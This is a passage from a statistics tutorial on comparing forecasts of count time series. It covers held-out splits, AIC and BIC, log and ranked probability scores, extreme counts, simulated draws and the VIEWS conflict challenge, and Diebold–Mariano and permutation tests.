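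Forecasting more than one step ahead also makes the calculations harder. INGARCH models usually have no simple formula for the predictive distribution beyond one step, so forecasters simulate many possible paths. A model with covariates such as the weather also needs forecasts of those covariates. The sum of the log scores at a longer horizon no longer corresponds to the probability of the whole held-out sequence, because each forecast is made without the counts just before its target. Two 12-month forecasts made a month apart also lack data from the same 11 months, so one unexpected outbreak can worsen many scores in a row.

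## Why hold out half the series

In the example of 240 monthly counts, the analyst used the first 120 for the initial fit and scored forecasts of the other 120. Starting the forecasts earlier would give more scores and a more precise mean, but the first forecasts would depend on poorly estimated parameters. If the score differences between two models are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their mean is 0.03 with 216 held-out counts, 0.05 with 120 and 0.10 with 24.

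Holding out half the series is a convention, and no theory shows that it is the best choice. Hansen and Timmermann found no accepted rule in economics in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012). Some researchers use the first 20 years of data for estimation, while others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for testing. One study of stock returns reported results for the last 70%, 50% and 10% of its data. Simonis and colleagues recommend holding out at least as many observations as the longest forecast horizon, but for one-step-ahead forecasts that minimum is a single observation.

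### What estimation costs

Suppose a model has the right form and the analyst estimates its one parameter by maximum likelihood from n counts. If the estimate is off by a small amount e, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast is about ½Ie², where I is the Fisher information, a measure of the information in one count about the parameter. The average of e² is about 1/(nI), so I cancels and the expected loss is about 1/(2n), as in the earlier comparison of windows. With k parameters it is about k/(2n).

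This loss applies to every estimated parameter, including one that the true model does not need. With an expanding window, such a parameter adds a loss of 1/240 in the first held-out forecast and slightly less in each later one. The total is about ½ log(240/120) = 0.35. It depends only on the proportion held out, so it would also be about 0.35 if the second half of a series of 2,400 counts were held out.

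The result varies around this average, and sometimes the larger model wins by luck. For linear regressions compared by squared error, Hansen and Timmermann derived the large-sample distribution of the larger model's total advantage, in units of the error variance:

√(1 − ρ) · (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ,

where ρ is the share of the data before the split, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. For count models, the same formula gives twice the larger model's advantage in total log score, provided the smaller model is correct. The table applies it to one surplus parameter and 240 counts.

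| Share held out | Number of forecasts | Average total cost of the surplus parameter | Chance that the larger model has the better mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 216 | 1.15 | 8% |
| 75% | 180 | 0.69 | 14% |
| 50% | 120 | 0.35 | 21% |
| 25% | 60 | 0.14 | 28% |
| 10% | 24 | 0.05 | 35% |

A long held-out part thus protects better against surplus parameters, but it can also lead to useful ones being rejected. Estimating a parameter from n counts worsens the expected score by about 1/(2n), so a parameter that would improve the score by 0.01 if its value were known improves forecasts only when it is estimated from more than 50 counts. If scoring starts after 24 counts, including this parameter makes the early forecasts worse on average, although someone who now has all 240 counts should include it.

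### Searching for a favourable split

There is no rule for where to split the series, so an analyst can try several splits and report the one that favours a preferred model. Hansen and Timmermann calculated how much this distorts a test of whether a larger model forecasts better than a smaller one. They considered every split between 10% and 90% of the sample. When the larger model had one useless extra parameter, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a false significant result for at least one split 15% of the time. With five useless parameters, the rate was almost 22%.

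Spurious improvements were most likely to appear when the held-out part was short. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the sample raised the error rate above 10%. Real improvements were easiest to detect when an early split left a long held-out part. These results assume stable parameters, and that assumption favours long held-out parts. With one extra parameter, Hansen and Timmermann would require the smallest p-value to be below about 1.3%, instead of 5%, to allow for a search over all the splits.

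*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) addresses the same problem for moving and expanding windows. The studies of monthly exchange rates it lists use estimation windows of 93 to 216 observations. An arbitrary window may miss a real advantage, and a window chosen after seeing the results may produce a false one. Rossi and Inoue therefore calculate the test statistic for all window sizes between 15% and 85% of the sample, take either the largest value or the average, and compare it with critical values that account for trying many window sizes. When they applied this to exchange rates, the evidence that economic models improve forecasts became much stronger.

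Whether a model forecasts significantly better than a benchmark can depend on where the series is split. In *Mixed difference integer-valued GARCH model for Z-valued time series*, Aknouche, Francq and Goto (2026) analysed 4,193 two-minute price changes, in cents, of Bank of America shares. They used their model to forecast the probability that the next change would not be negative, and compared these forecasts with the running average of past outcomes. The model was significantly better when forecasting started at observation 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.028. For starts at 3,500 and 4,000, which left 694 and 194 forecasts, the p-values were 0.095 and 0.078.

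The model still had the lower average error in these last two comparisons, and Aknouche and colleagues suggest that the test had lost power. They used absolute error, not the log score. For a yes-or-no outcome, the absolute error of a forecast probability is 1 minus the probability given to what happened, so it is improper in the same way as the linear score. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of the split than about the quality of the model's probabilities.

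An analyst who fixes the split before seeing any scores can't search for one that favors a particular model. Half is an easy proportion to fix in advance. In a series of a few hundred counts, it leaves a reasonable number for both fitting and scoring, but a series of 40 may be too short to divide at all.

### Comparison with AIC and BIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compare models without holding out any data. The analyst fits each model once to the whole series and adds a penalty for its parameters. On the scale of a total log score, without the usual factor of 2, they are

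AIC: −log L + k,  BIC: −log L + (k/2) log n,

where L is the likelihood at the estimated parameters. For 240 counts, the penalty per parameter is 1 for AIC and 2.74 for BIC.

These penalties are much larger than the held-out loss of 0.35, but part of each offsets the gain in log L that a surplus parameter produces by fitting chance variation. That gain is about 0.5 on average, so the parameter's net disadvantage is 0.5 under AIC and 2.24 under BIC.

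Hansen and Timmermann (2015, *Comment*) explain where AIC's penalty comes from, using a regression with k useless predictors and an error variance of 1. Estimating the coefficients reduces the sum of squared errors by k on average in the data used for fitting, and increases it by k on average in a new sample of the same size. Each change is k/2 on the log-score scale, so the model's total log score is better by k on the fitted data than on new data, on average. AIC's penalty corrects for this difference.

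| Method, for 240 counts | Penalty per parameter | Average net disadvantage of a surplus parameter | Chance of choosing the model with the surplus parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out half, expanding window | none | 0.35 | 21% |
| AIC | 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| BIC | 2.74 | 2.24 | 2% |

The first two percentages stay the same however long the series is, while the percentage for BIC falls towards 0. After 240 counts, choosing a surplus parameter worsens the log score by only about 0.002 per forecast. This mistake matters more to someone who wants to know whether, for example, last month's count affects this month's.

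### A likelihood built forecast by forecast

The total log score is closely related to a likelihood. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging statistical methods by their one-step-ahead forecasts and called this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* points out that, unlike in cross-validation, no two observations can each help predict the other.

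The product of the one-step-ahead probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence of counts. If a Bayesian forecaster starts with the first observation and averages over the parameters at each step, this product is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, the usual Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. The difference between two models' total log scores is therefore the log of the Bayes factor.

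For example, a series might contain only two counts, 2 and then 4. Model A is a Poisson distribution with a known mean of 3, so it gives the counts probabilities of 0.224 and 0.168. Model B is a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean and an exponential prior with mean 1. It gives the first count a probability of 0.125 and, after the prior is updated on that count, gives the second a probability of 0.055. The total log scores are 3.28 for A and 4.98 for B. The difference of 1.70 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.5 in favour of A. Averaging the joint probability of the two counts over B's prior in a single step leads to the same Bayes factor.

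The Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior. If model B instead used a gamma prior with mean 3 and shape 3, the Bayes factor would fall from 5.5 to 1.8. Scoring only the held-out half reduces this dependence, because the first half already provides much of the information about the model's parameters. The result is still a Bayes factor, but it is conditional on the first half. Triantafyllopoulos (2013), in *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting*, defines such a Bayes factor for the last k observations of a series, including count series, as a product of ratios of one-step-ahead probabilities.

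Plug-in forecasts do not give an exact marginal likelihood. Gneiting and Raftery describe Dawid's result that the ratios between the total plug-in log score, the log marginal likelihood and the BIC value approach 1 as the sample grows. This is a weak form of agreement, because the totals grow with the length of the series and the differences between them can grow too.

Estimation error explains the link with BIC more directly. If plug-in forecasting starts after a small fixed number of counts, the losses of 1/(2n) from estimation error add up to roughly ½ log n per parameter, which is BIC's penalty. Scoring only the second half leaves out most of this total, because the losses are largest for forecasts made from very few counts.

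### The case against holding data out

If the aim is to decide which model is right, ignoring the forecasts in the first half wastes information. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, examined why tests on the full sample find predictability more often than tests on held-out data. Many researchers took this as a sign that the full-sample findings were spurious. Inoue and Kilian concluded that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change was a plausible explanation. In their 2002 working paper, they suggested that the difference arises because splitting the sample loses information, so the held-out test can miss a relationship that exists.

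Inoue and Kilian also rejected the idea that held-out tests prevent data mining. A researcher who has finished a rolling comparison knows every model's held-out performance and can try other predictors before publishing. With critical values that allow for this search, held-out and full-sample tests are equally reliable when no predictive relationship exists, and the full-sample test has more power in many practical cases. But Inoue and Kilian were testing whether a predictive relationship exists. They note that choosing the better forecasting model is a different problem, in which a misspecified model may be the best choice.

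Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, made a similar complaint about the test he developed with Mariano. They intended it for comparing forecasts, but much of the later literature used it to compare models. He considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling for that purpose.

*Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2013) showed that, for nested linear models, a common held-out test is equivalent to the Wald statistic from the full sample minus the one from the part before the split. A Wald statistic measures how far the estimated extra parameters are from 0, relative to their uncertainty, so the held-out test subtracts the evidence in the first part. Diebold concluded that, at least in this setting, holding out data loses information and has no extra benefit.

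Holding out half the series substantially reduces the chance of selecting the parameter that improves the mean log score by 0.01 per forecast. With 240 counts, large-sample theory puts the chance of selecting the model that includes it at 67%, compared with 78% for AIC. In this ideal case, AIC is also less likely to select a surplus parameter. Diebold (2017) describes later work showing that bagging can considerably reduce the inefficiency of choosing models by held-out forecasts. Bagging repeats the selection and fitting on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts.

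### Reasons to hold data out anyway

The calculation in AIC's favour assumes that the larger model is correctly specified, which is often untrue of count models. Suppose an analyst fits Poisson models to negative binomial counts with mean 5 and variance 17.5. Because the variance is 3.5 times the Poisson variance, a surplus parameter raises the log-likelihood by 1.75 on average instead of 0.5. AIC still subtracts only 1, so it now favours the surplus parameter on average, and the chance that it selects the parameter rises from 16% to 45%. The chance of selecting it by the score on the held-out half stays at 21%, because the expected loss from estimating the parameter grows in the same proportion as the random variation. The analyst could correct AIC for overdispersion, but only after noticing it.

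Held-out comparisons also make it harder to find a false winner by trying many models. Hansen and Timmermann, in their 2015 reply to Diebold, simulated 50 observations that no predictor could explain. A regression with four useless predictors had a 5% chance of reducing the sum of squared errors by at least 9.49 in the data used for fitting, which would be 4.7 on the log-score scale. To have the same chance in new data, a researcher had to choose the best of 4,845 such regressions. In a 2013 blog post, Diebold had called it "potentially a very big deal" that held-out comparisons appeared harder to trick.

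This protection comes from the accuracy that larger models lose in new data because they have more parameters to estimate, so it is weaker if the analyst uses a test that adjusts for that loss. It also does little to protect against a search among models with the same number of parameters, because their losses are roughly equal. Inoue and Kilian's warning about reusing the same held-out data still applies, and Hansen and Timmermann agree that out-of-sample comparisons are "no panacea".

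Forecasting through the held-out part is also useful because the series may change. A sequence of scores can show when a model stopped forecasting well, while a full-sample likelihood with constant parameters describes the whole period with a single fit.

The analyst may also want to judge the whole forecasting procedure, not just the final fitted model. A health department might re-fit its model every month to the last five years of data and choose the lags again each January. AIC and BIC cannot compare this routine with one that re-fits to all past data, because the two may use the same model and differ only in how they fit it. AIC and BIC also require a likelihood and a count of parameters, which some machine-learning methods do not have. The mean log score uses only the probability that each procedure gave to the next observed count.

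Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both full-sample and held-out results, because good held-out results are more likely to be due to luck when the model fits the full sample poorly. For count models fitted by maximum likelihood, this takes little extra work, since one more fit to the whole series gives the AIC and BIC.

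## Impossible outcomes, extreme counts and simulated forecasts

The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a model that gives the observed count a probability of 0 gets an infinite log score for that period. Its mean log score is then also infinite, however good its other forecasts were. If two models each give a probability of 0 to an observed count, both means are infinite and the analyst cannot use them to rank the models.

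Poisson and negative binomial forecasts avoid this because they give every count a positive probability. Other forecasts have an upper limit. An INAR model with at most two arrivals a month gives zero probability to a rise of three, and a forecast built from the past frequencies of the burn claims, which never exceeded 2, gives zero probability to a count of 3. Software can also round a positive probability to zero. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 4, a count of 250 has a log score of about 791, but its probability is too small for a computer to store in the usual number format. A program that calculates the probability before taking the logarithm therefore returns an infinite score. Working with log probabilities throughout avoids the error.

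The argument for the infinite penalty is that a probability of 0 means the count cannot occur, so a single occurrence refutes the model. The model then also gives the whole held-out sequence a probability of 0, so a Bayesian would discard the model whatever its prior probability. In the betting interpretation, a forecaster who put no money on that count loses all their money when it occurs.

The objection to an infinite penalty is that the recorded count may be wrong. If a clerk types 40 instead of 4, that error alone can make a model's mean score infinite and determine the result of the comparison. Capping the penalty, as FluSight does, keeps the mean finite but makes the score improper.

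### How fast the penalty grows

Even a finite penalty can determine which model scores best. The table gives the log scores of three forecasts, each with a mean of 4. The third is a beta negative binomial, which *BNB autoregressions for modeling integer-valued time series with extreme observations* (Gorgi, 2019) uses for series with outliers. It is a negative binomial whose success probability follows a beta distribution, and its tail parameter α controls how slowly the probabilities of large counts fall.

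| Observed count | Poisson | Negative binomial, size 2 | Beta negative binomial, r = 2, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.24 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 18.61 | 7.26 | 6.12 |
| 40 | 58.87 | 14.70 | 8.94 |
| 80 | 166.77 | 30.24 | 12.32 |

Around a count of 40, each additional event adds about 2.3 to the Poisson penalty, 0.4 to the negative binomial penalty and 0.1 to the beta negative binomial penalty. As the count rises, the increase per event keeps growing for the Poisson, levels off for the negative binomial and shrinks towards 0 for the beta negative binomial.

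Suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4, and an analyst compares that forecast with the negative binomial. Over 119 correctly recorded counts, the Poisson forecast gains about 0.21 per period, or 25 in total. If the 120th and last count is a 4 mistyped as 40, the Poisson forecast loses 44 on that count, and the negative binomial, which is the wrong model, finishes ahead by an average of 0.16 per period.

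If the 40 is genuine, the same result is reasonable, because the Poisson forecast gave it a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The analyst should then look for a model with a heavier tail. Gorgi did this for monthly police reports of narcotics trafficking in Sydney from 1995 to 2016, which had exceptional peaks in August 2000, March 2008 and May 2015. Replacing the negative binomial with the beta negative binomial in an INGARCH model raised the log-likelihood from −821.2 to −807.7, or about 0.05 per month, with one extra parameter. Both log-likelihoods come from the data used to fit the models, so they do not measure how well either model forecasts.

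An extreme count can also spoil the forecasts that follow it. In Gorgi's negative binomial INGARCH model, the estimated weight on the last count is 0.31, so a count 50 above normal raises the next expected count by about 15. He therefore tried an equation that limits the influence of any single count. Adding it to the model with the heavier-tailed distribution improved the log-likelihood by only another 0.6, so nearly all the gain came from the distribution.

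### Three other proper scores

The formula for the ranked probability score, the distance-sensitive score introduced earlier, uses F(k) for the forecast probability of a count of at most k. The term 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if y ≤ k and 0 otherwise:

ranked probability score = Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²,  summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The score is in the same units as the counts, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number. It is strictly proper among forecasts with a finite mean. Putting probability close to the observed count improves the score, so a forecast can score well even if it gives that count a probability of 0.

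The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Dawid–Sebastiani score = [(y − μ)/σ]² + 2 log σ.

This is convenient when a forecaster publishes only a mean and variance, but the score ignores the rest of the distribution. An equal mixture of Poisson distributions with means 2 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, as does a negative binomial with mean 4 and size 4, so the two forecasts get the same score for every count. The score is proper, but such ties mean it is not strictly proper. It is undefined for a forecast with zero variance.

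The Brier score for counts is the quadratic score from the discussion of propriety, written here as a penalty:

Brier score = Σ p(k)² − 2p(y),  summed over all counts k.

The quadratic score always lies between −1 and 1, so no single count can dominate the average. But it is almost the same whether the forecast gave the observed count a probability of 0.001 or 0. Like the log score, it also ignores how far the counts the forecast considered likely are from the observed count.

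The next table shows all four scores for the Poisson and negative binomial forecasts with mean 4, calculated with the formulas that RDocumentation gives for the tscount package.

| Score | Poisson, count 3 | Negative binomial, count 3 | Poisson, count 40 | Negative binomial, count 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.63 | 2.03 | 58.87 | 14.70 |
| Ranked probability | 0.59 | 0.73 | 34.89 | 34.18 |
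| Dawid–Sebastiani | 1.64 | 2.57 | 325.39 | 110.48 |
| Brier | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Held and Meyer describe the log score as sensitive to outliers and the ranked probability score as less so. In the table, a count of 40 gives both forecasts a very bad ranked probability score, but both miss by about 36, so most of the penalty cancels in the difference. In the example with the typing error, the Poisson forecast gains about 13 in total under this score on the other 119 counts and loses only 0.7 on the false 40, so the right model stays ahead. It also stays ahead under the Brier score, but the wrong model comes out ahead under the Dawid–Sebastiani score because that penalty grows with the square of the distance.

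### When the log and ranked probability scores disagree

Suppose a hospital usually sees zero to two cases of an infection a week, but has a 1% chance each week of an outbreak with ten cases. Forecast A is almost exactly right about ordinary weeks but puts the chance of an outbreak at 0.01%. Forecast B has the right chance of an outbreak but underestimates how often there are no cases.

| | 0 cases | 1 case | 2 cases | 10 cases | Expected log score above the best possible | Expected ranked probability score above the best possible |
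|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.0008 |
| Forecast B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.0100 |

B has the better log score because A understates the chance of an outbreak by a factor of 100. The ranked probability score is better for A because it depends on differences between probabilities, and 0.01 differs from 0.0001 by less than 0.01. A manager planning staff for ordinary weeks would be right to choose A, but B is the better forecast for an official deciding whether to keep an isolation ward ready, because that decision depends on whether an outbreak is likely once in two years or once in two centuries.

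In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) call the choice between a local score and one that is sensitive to distance "ultimately subjective". The hospital example suggests that the choice is less subjective once the user knows which errors are harmful.

### Forecasts that exist only as simulated draws

Many models have no formula for the predictive distribution, so the forecaster simulates a large number of counts and estimates the probability of y by the share of draws equal to y. If the observed count never appears among the draws, its estimated probability is 0 and the log score is infinite, even if the model gives that count a positive probability.

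This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4, and the forecaster simulates new draws from that distribution for each of 120 periods. With 100 draws per forecast, the chance that at least one observed count is missing from its draws is 81%. With 1,000 draws, it is still 10%. Counts that do appear can have noisy scores. A count with a probability of 0.01 appears 10 times on average among 1,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about 3, so its log score is typically off by about 0.3.

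A better method is available when the simulation only accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, as in most Bayesian count models. Given one draw θᵢ of the parameters, the one-step-ahead forecast is usually an ordinary Poisson, negative binomial or INAR distribution with exact probabilities. The forecaster can average these probabilities over the m parameter draws:

P(y) ≈ (1/m) Σ P(y | θᵢ),  summed over i = 1, …, m.

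Suppose three draws of a Poisson mean are 3, 4 and 5, and the observed count is 12. The three Poisson distributions give this count probabilities of 0.00006, 0.00064 and 0.00343. The average probability is 0.00138, which gives a log score of 6.59. Averaging the three log scores instead would give 7.61, which is not the score of the averaged forecast. Simulating one count from each distribution would almost certainly not have produced a 12.

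Krüger and colleagues tested this method on a continuous forecast whose true distribution they knew. Under the log score, averaging over 50 parameter draws came closer to the true distribution than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the continuous version of the ranked probability score, 150 draws were enough. The same approach works more than one step ahead if the forecaster simulates each path up to the period before the target and uses exact probabilities for the final step.

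*Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* uses this remedy for disease counts in 12 districts and six age groups. It multiplies the 72 negative binomial probabilities for each of 6,000 posterior draws, averages the products and takes the logarithm of the average.

The method fails when the model has no exact conditional probabilities, or when an organiser receives only the simulated counts. One can then smooth the draws so that each adds some probability to neighbouring counts. Held and Meyer mention this option. But in simulations by Krüger and colleagues, the log scores of smoothed forecasts varied widely between repetitions, even with many draws. The score depends heavily on how fast the smoothed tail falls, which the forecaster sets by choosing the smoothing method.

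Another shortcut is to replace the draws with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. As Krüger and colleagues point out, the log score then ranks models exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score of the draws would, which means the analyst has changed the scoring rule without saying so.

### The VIEWS challenge

Organisers can also group the counts into bins and make sure that no bin is empty, as in the 2023/24 prediction challenge run by VIEWS, an early-warning project for political violence. Thirteen teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts involving a state, either for every country or for small grid cells in Africa and the Middle East (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). About 87% of the country observations and 99% of the grid observations were 0.

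Teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and made similar forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October. The forecasts were therefore 3 to 14 months ahead, rather than one step ahead. One team fitted its tree-based models to all the data available before each forecast window (*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, 2025).

Teams submitted between 15 and 1,000 draws for each forecast. The organisers calculated the log score, which they call the ignorance score, as follows:

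1. Resample the forecast to exactly 1,000 draws.
2. Sort the draws into 11 bins. Zero has its own bin, nine ranges that widen from 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10 up to 501–1,000 follow, and the last bin takes everything above 1,000.
3. Add one artificial draw to every bin, for a total of 1,011.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of draws in the bin that contains the observed count.

The score ranges from 0.014 bits at best to log₂ 1,011 = 9.98 bits (6.92 in natural logarithms) at worst. The artificial draws make it improper, because a forecaster can offset them by reporting slightly more certainty than she has, though the gain is tiny. Hegre and colleagues write that binning makes the score improper, but bins fixed in advance, like the ranges discussed earlier, do not have this effect.

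The maximum penalty is arbitrary. With one artificial draw per bin, a benchmark that always forecasts exactly zero deaths has a mean score of 1.59 bits for countries, which implies that about 16% of the country-months had deaths. Its mean would be about 2.10 bits with a tenth of a draw per bin, and infinite with no artificial draws. The penalty for an empty bin also depends on the number of real draws. With 100 real draws, it would be 6.79 bits instead of 9.98. The documentation of the scoring code, *evaluate submissions*, therefore requires that all models compared on this score have the same number of samples.

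Resampling can also cause problems. Hegre and colleagues give an example with six draws: 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4. For an observed count of 10, they report a score of 2.46 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18. None of the six draws lies in the bin from 6 to 10, so simply repeating them would have led to the maximum penalty. The resampling function they name interpolates between successive draws, which may explain why the bin has any probability. If so, the score depends on the arbitrary order in which a team lists its draws.

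Hegre and colleagues made the continuous ranked probability score (for counts, the same as the ranked probability score) the main measure, partly because the ordinary log score would regularly have been infinite. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists both scores for the country forecasts from 2018 to 2023. The table shows six of the 20 models.

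| Model | Ranked probability score | Ignorance score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.86 | 0.68 |
| Observed Markov model | 45.90 | 0.58 |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 47.90 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian process Markov model | 55.01 | 8.90 |
| Always exactly zero | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| Negative binomial additive model | about 9.5 million | 0.72 |

The negative binomial additive model has a slightly better ignorance score than the temporal fusion transformer, although its ranked probability score is about 200,000 times as high. The additive model must sometimes have forecast absurdly large numbers of deaths. The ignorance score puts all draws above 1,000 into one bin, so a draw of a billion deaths affects it no more than a draw of 1,001.

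The Gaussian process Markov model has the opposite problem of giving 0 too little probability. About 84% of the observed counts were 0, so its mean log score of 8.90 bits is possible only if it typically gave 0 a probability below 1%. Its ranked probability score is still slightly better than the zero benchmark's, because that score penalizes a forecast of one or two deaths only slightly when the count is 0. Such a forecast might be acceptable for estimating the total number of deaths, but it is useless for predicting whether a country will be at peace.

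Randahl and Vegelius's own entry, the observed Markov model, has the best ignorance score in the full list. It simulates whether a country is peaceful, escalating, at war or de-escalating. In two of those states there are exactly zero deaths, which probably helps the model give the zero bin a suitable probability.

The ranked probability score has a weakness with extreme counts, because a few large wars can dominate the average. For a benchmark that draws from a Poisson distribution with the last observed count as its mean, the ranked probability score rose from 9.48 in 2019 to 678.96 in 2023, while the ignorance score rose only from 1.05 to 1.12 bits. The ranked probability score is robust when the forecasts being compared have similar means, but not when one model's mean is wrong by thousands.

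### Checking the scores one by one

An analyst should look at the individual scores, which tscount returns on request, before trusting their mean. Sorting the periods by the difference between two models' scores shows whether a single count decided the comparison, as the count of 10 did in the eight-count example.

If that count is a recording error, the analyst should correct it and repeat the whole comparison, since the false value also affected later fits and forecasts. If it is genuine, the analyst should keep it, because leaving out large counts for being large favours models with thin tails, whose main fault is that they give such counts too little probability. Reporting the mean both with and without the extreme count still helps readers see how much the result depends on it.

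Leaving infinite log scores out of the mean removes the periods in which the model failed. For the burn claims, a forecast that always gives a count of zero probability 1 would then have a perfect mean log score of 0, although it was wrong in 16% of the months. The analyst should instead report how many scores are infinite and whether each zero probability comes from the model or from the calculation.

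Held and Meyer recommend calculating several scores for a more robust comparison. For counts, the ranked probability score is a good addition to the log score because it is strictly proper, stays finite when a forecast gives the observed count zero probability, and is easy to calculate from draws. The analyst should name both scores before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever one favours the model they prefer.

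A disagreement between the scores can then point to a specific fault. Held and Meyer forecast influenza counts up to 30 weeks ahead with the surveillance package's model and with ARIMA, a standard time-series model, which they fitted to the logarithms of the counts. The package's model had a better Dawid–Sebastiani score than the ARIMA model but a worse log score (9.25 against 8.88). Another count model had a much worse Dawid–Sebastiani score than either, and plots of its forecasts suggested that this was because its prediction ranges were far too wide.

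## Whether a difference in mean scores is more than chance

When two models forecast the same counts, an analyst can subtract one model's log score from the other's in each period. In the eight-count example, the Poisson score minus the geometric score is −0.53, 0.44, −0.75 and 2.61 for the four held-out counts. The mean difference is 0.44, in favour of the geometric model. The standard deviation of the differences is 1.54, so the standard error of the mean is 1.54/√4 = 0.77. The mean is only 0.57 times its standard error, and a 95% confidence interval for the expected difference runs from −2.0 to 2.9. Because this interval includes zero, the four forecasts don't show which model has the better expected score.

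The standard error comes from the spread of the differences, not the spread of each model's scores, because a surprising count usually worsens both scores. For example, both models had their worst score at the count of 10. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.29.

The gain from pairing is larger when the models are similar. For example, the earlier forecaster who knows each month's rate and the one who adds 0.5 to it have expected scores that differ by 0.037. Their scores have standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.65, but the standard deviation of the paired differences is only 0.26. With about 205 forecasts, the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the analyst scored the two forecasters on separate sets of months, reaching that ratio would take about 2,860 forecasts from each.

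### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test is the one that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It divides the mean difference by an estimate of its standard error. Let d̄ be the mean of n score differences and h the number of steps ahead. In the form that *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to Canadian unemployment and inflation, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √{[γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)] / n}.

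Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their autocovariance at lag k, which measures how strongly differences k periods apart move together. If the models have the same expected score and the series is long and stable, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The autocovariances matter most for forecasts several steps ahead, because one outbreak can affect many overlapping forecasts and produce a long run of similar score differences. A hundred such differences contain much less information than a hundred independent ones.

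Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold added a correction for small samples in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and takes the critical values from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 24 forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is 0.52, so the correction almost halves the statistic. For 120 one-step-ahead forecasts it is 0.996.

For one-step-ahead forecasts, the formula contains no autocovariances, and the corrected statistic equals that of an ordinary paired t-test. In the eight-count example, the correction reduces the statistic from 0.66 to 0.57, which gives a p-value of 0.61.

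However, the differences can be correlated even one step ahead. When a model gives the true distribution at every step, nothing in the past predicts whether the next count will be unusually high or low for its forecast, but the model's advantage over a rival can still persist. For example, a model that represents epidemics better will tend to score higher than its rival in every week of an epidemic and gain little between epidemics. Suppose neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, which dies away geometrically at longer lags. The true standard error is then 1.36 times the one from the simple formula, so a ratio of 2.2, which looks significant, falls to 1.6 when corrected.

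A common remedy is to include some autocovariances anyway, with weights that fall as the lag grows. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) uses the Newey–West weights, 1 − k/(q + 1) for lag k, with q equal to 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded down. For 120 forecasts, q is 4 and the weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In the example, they would raise the standard error by a factor of about 1.27, which is most of the necessary correction. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) instead averages the differences in squared error within each month and tests the monthly averages, which have little autocorrelation. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) warn in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* that the choice of variance estimator can greatly affect whether the test is valid.

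A non-significant result does not show that two models forecast equally well. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two sets of neural networks with the rule that tomorrow's S&P 500 index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15, which favoured the simple rule but were not significant. The paper concludes that the test had too little power to show a difference, not that the networks matched the rule. A confidence interval makes this easier to see than a p-value because it shows how large the difference could plausibly be.

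### Swapping the models' labels

A paired permutation test avoids the normal approximation. It assumes that if the two models are equally good, their scores in each period are interchangeable. Swapping the two scores reverses the sign of that period's difference. The analyst reverses the signs in every possible combination, or in several thousand random ones, and counts how often the mean difference is at least as far from 0 as the observed one.

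Four differences have 16 possible combinations of signs. In the eight-count example, 14 of them give a mean at least as far from 0 as 0.44, so the p-value is 0.875. Even if one model had scored better in all four periods, the p-value could not have been below 2/16 = 0.125. An analyst needs at least six forecasts before this test can reach the 5% level.

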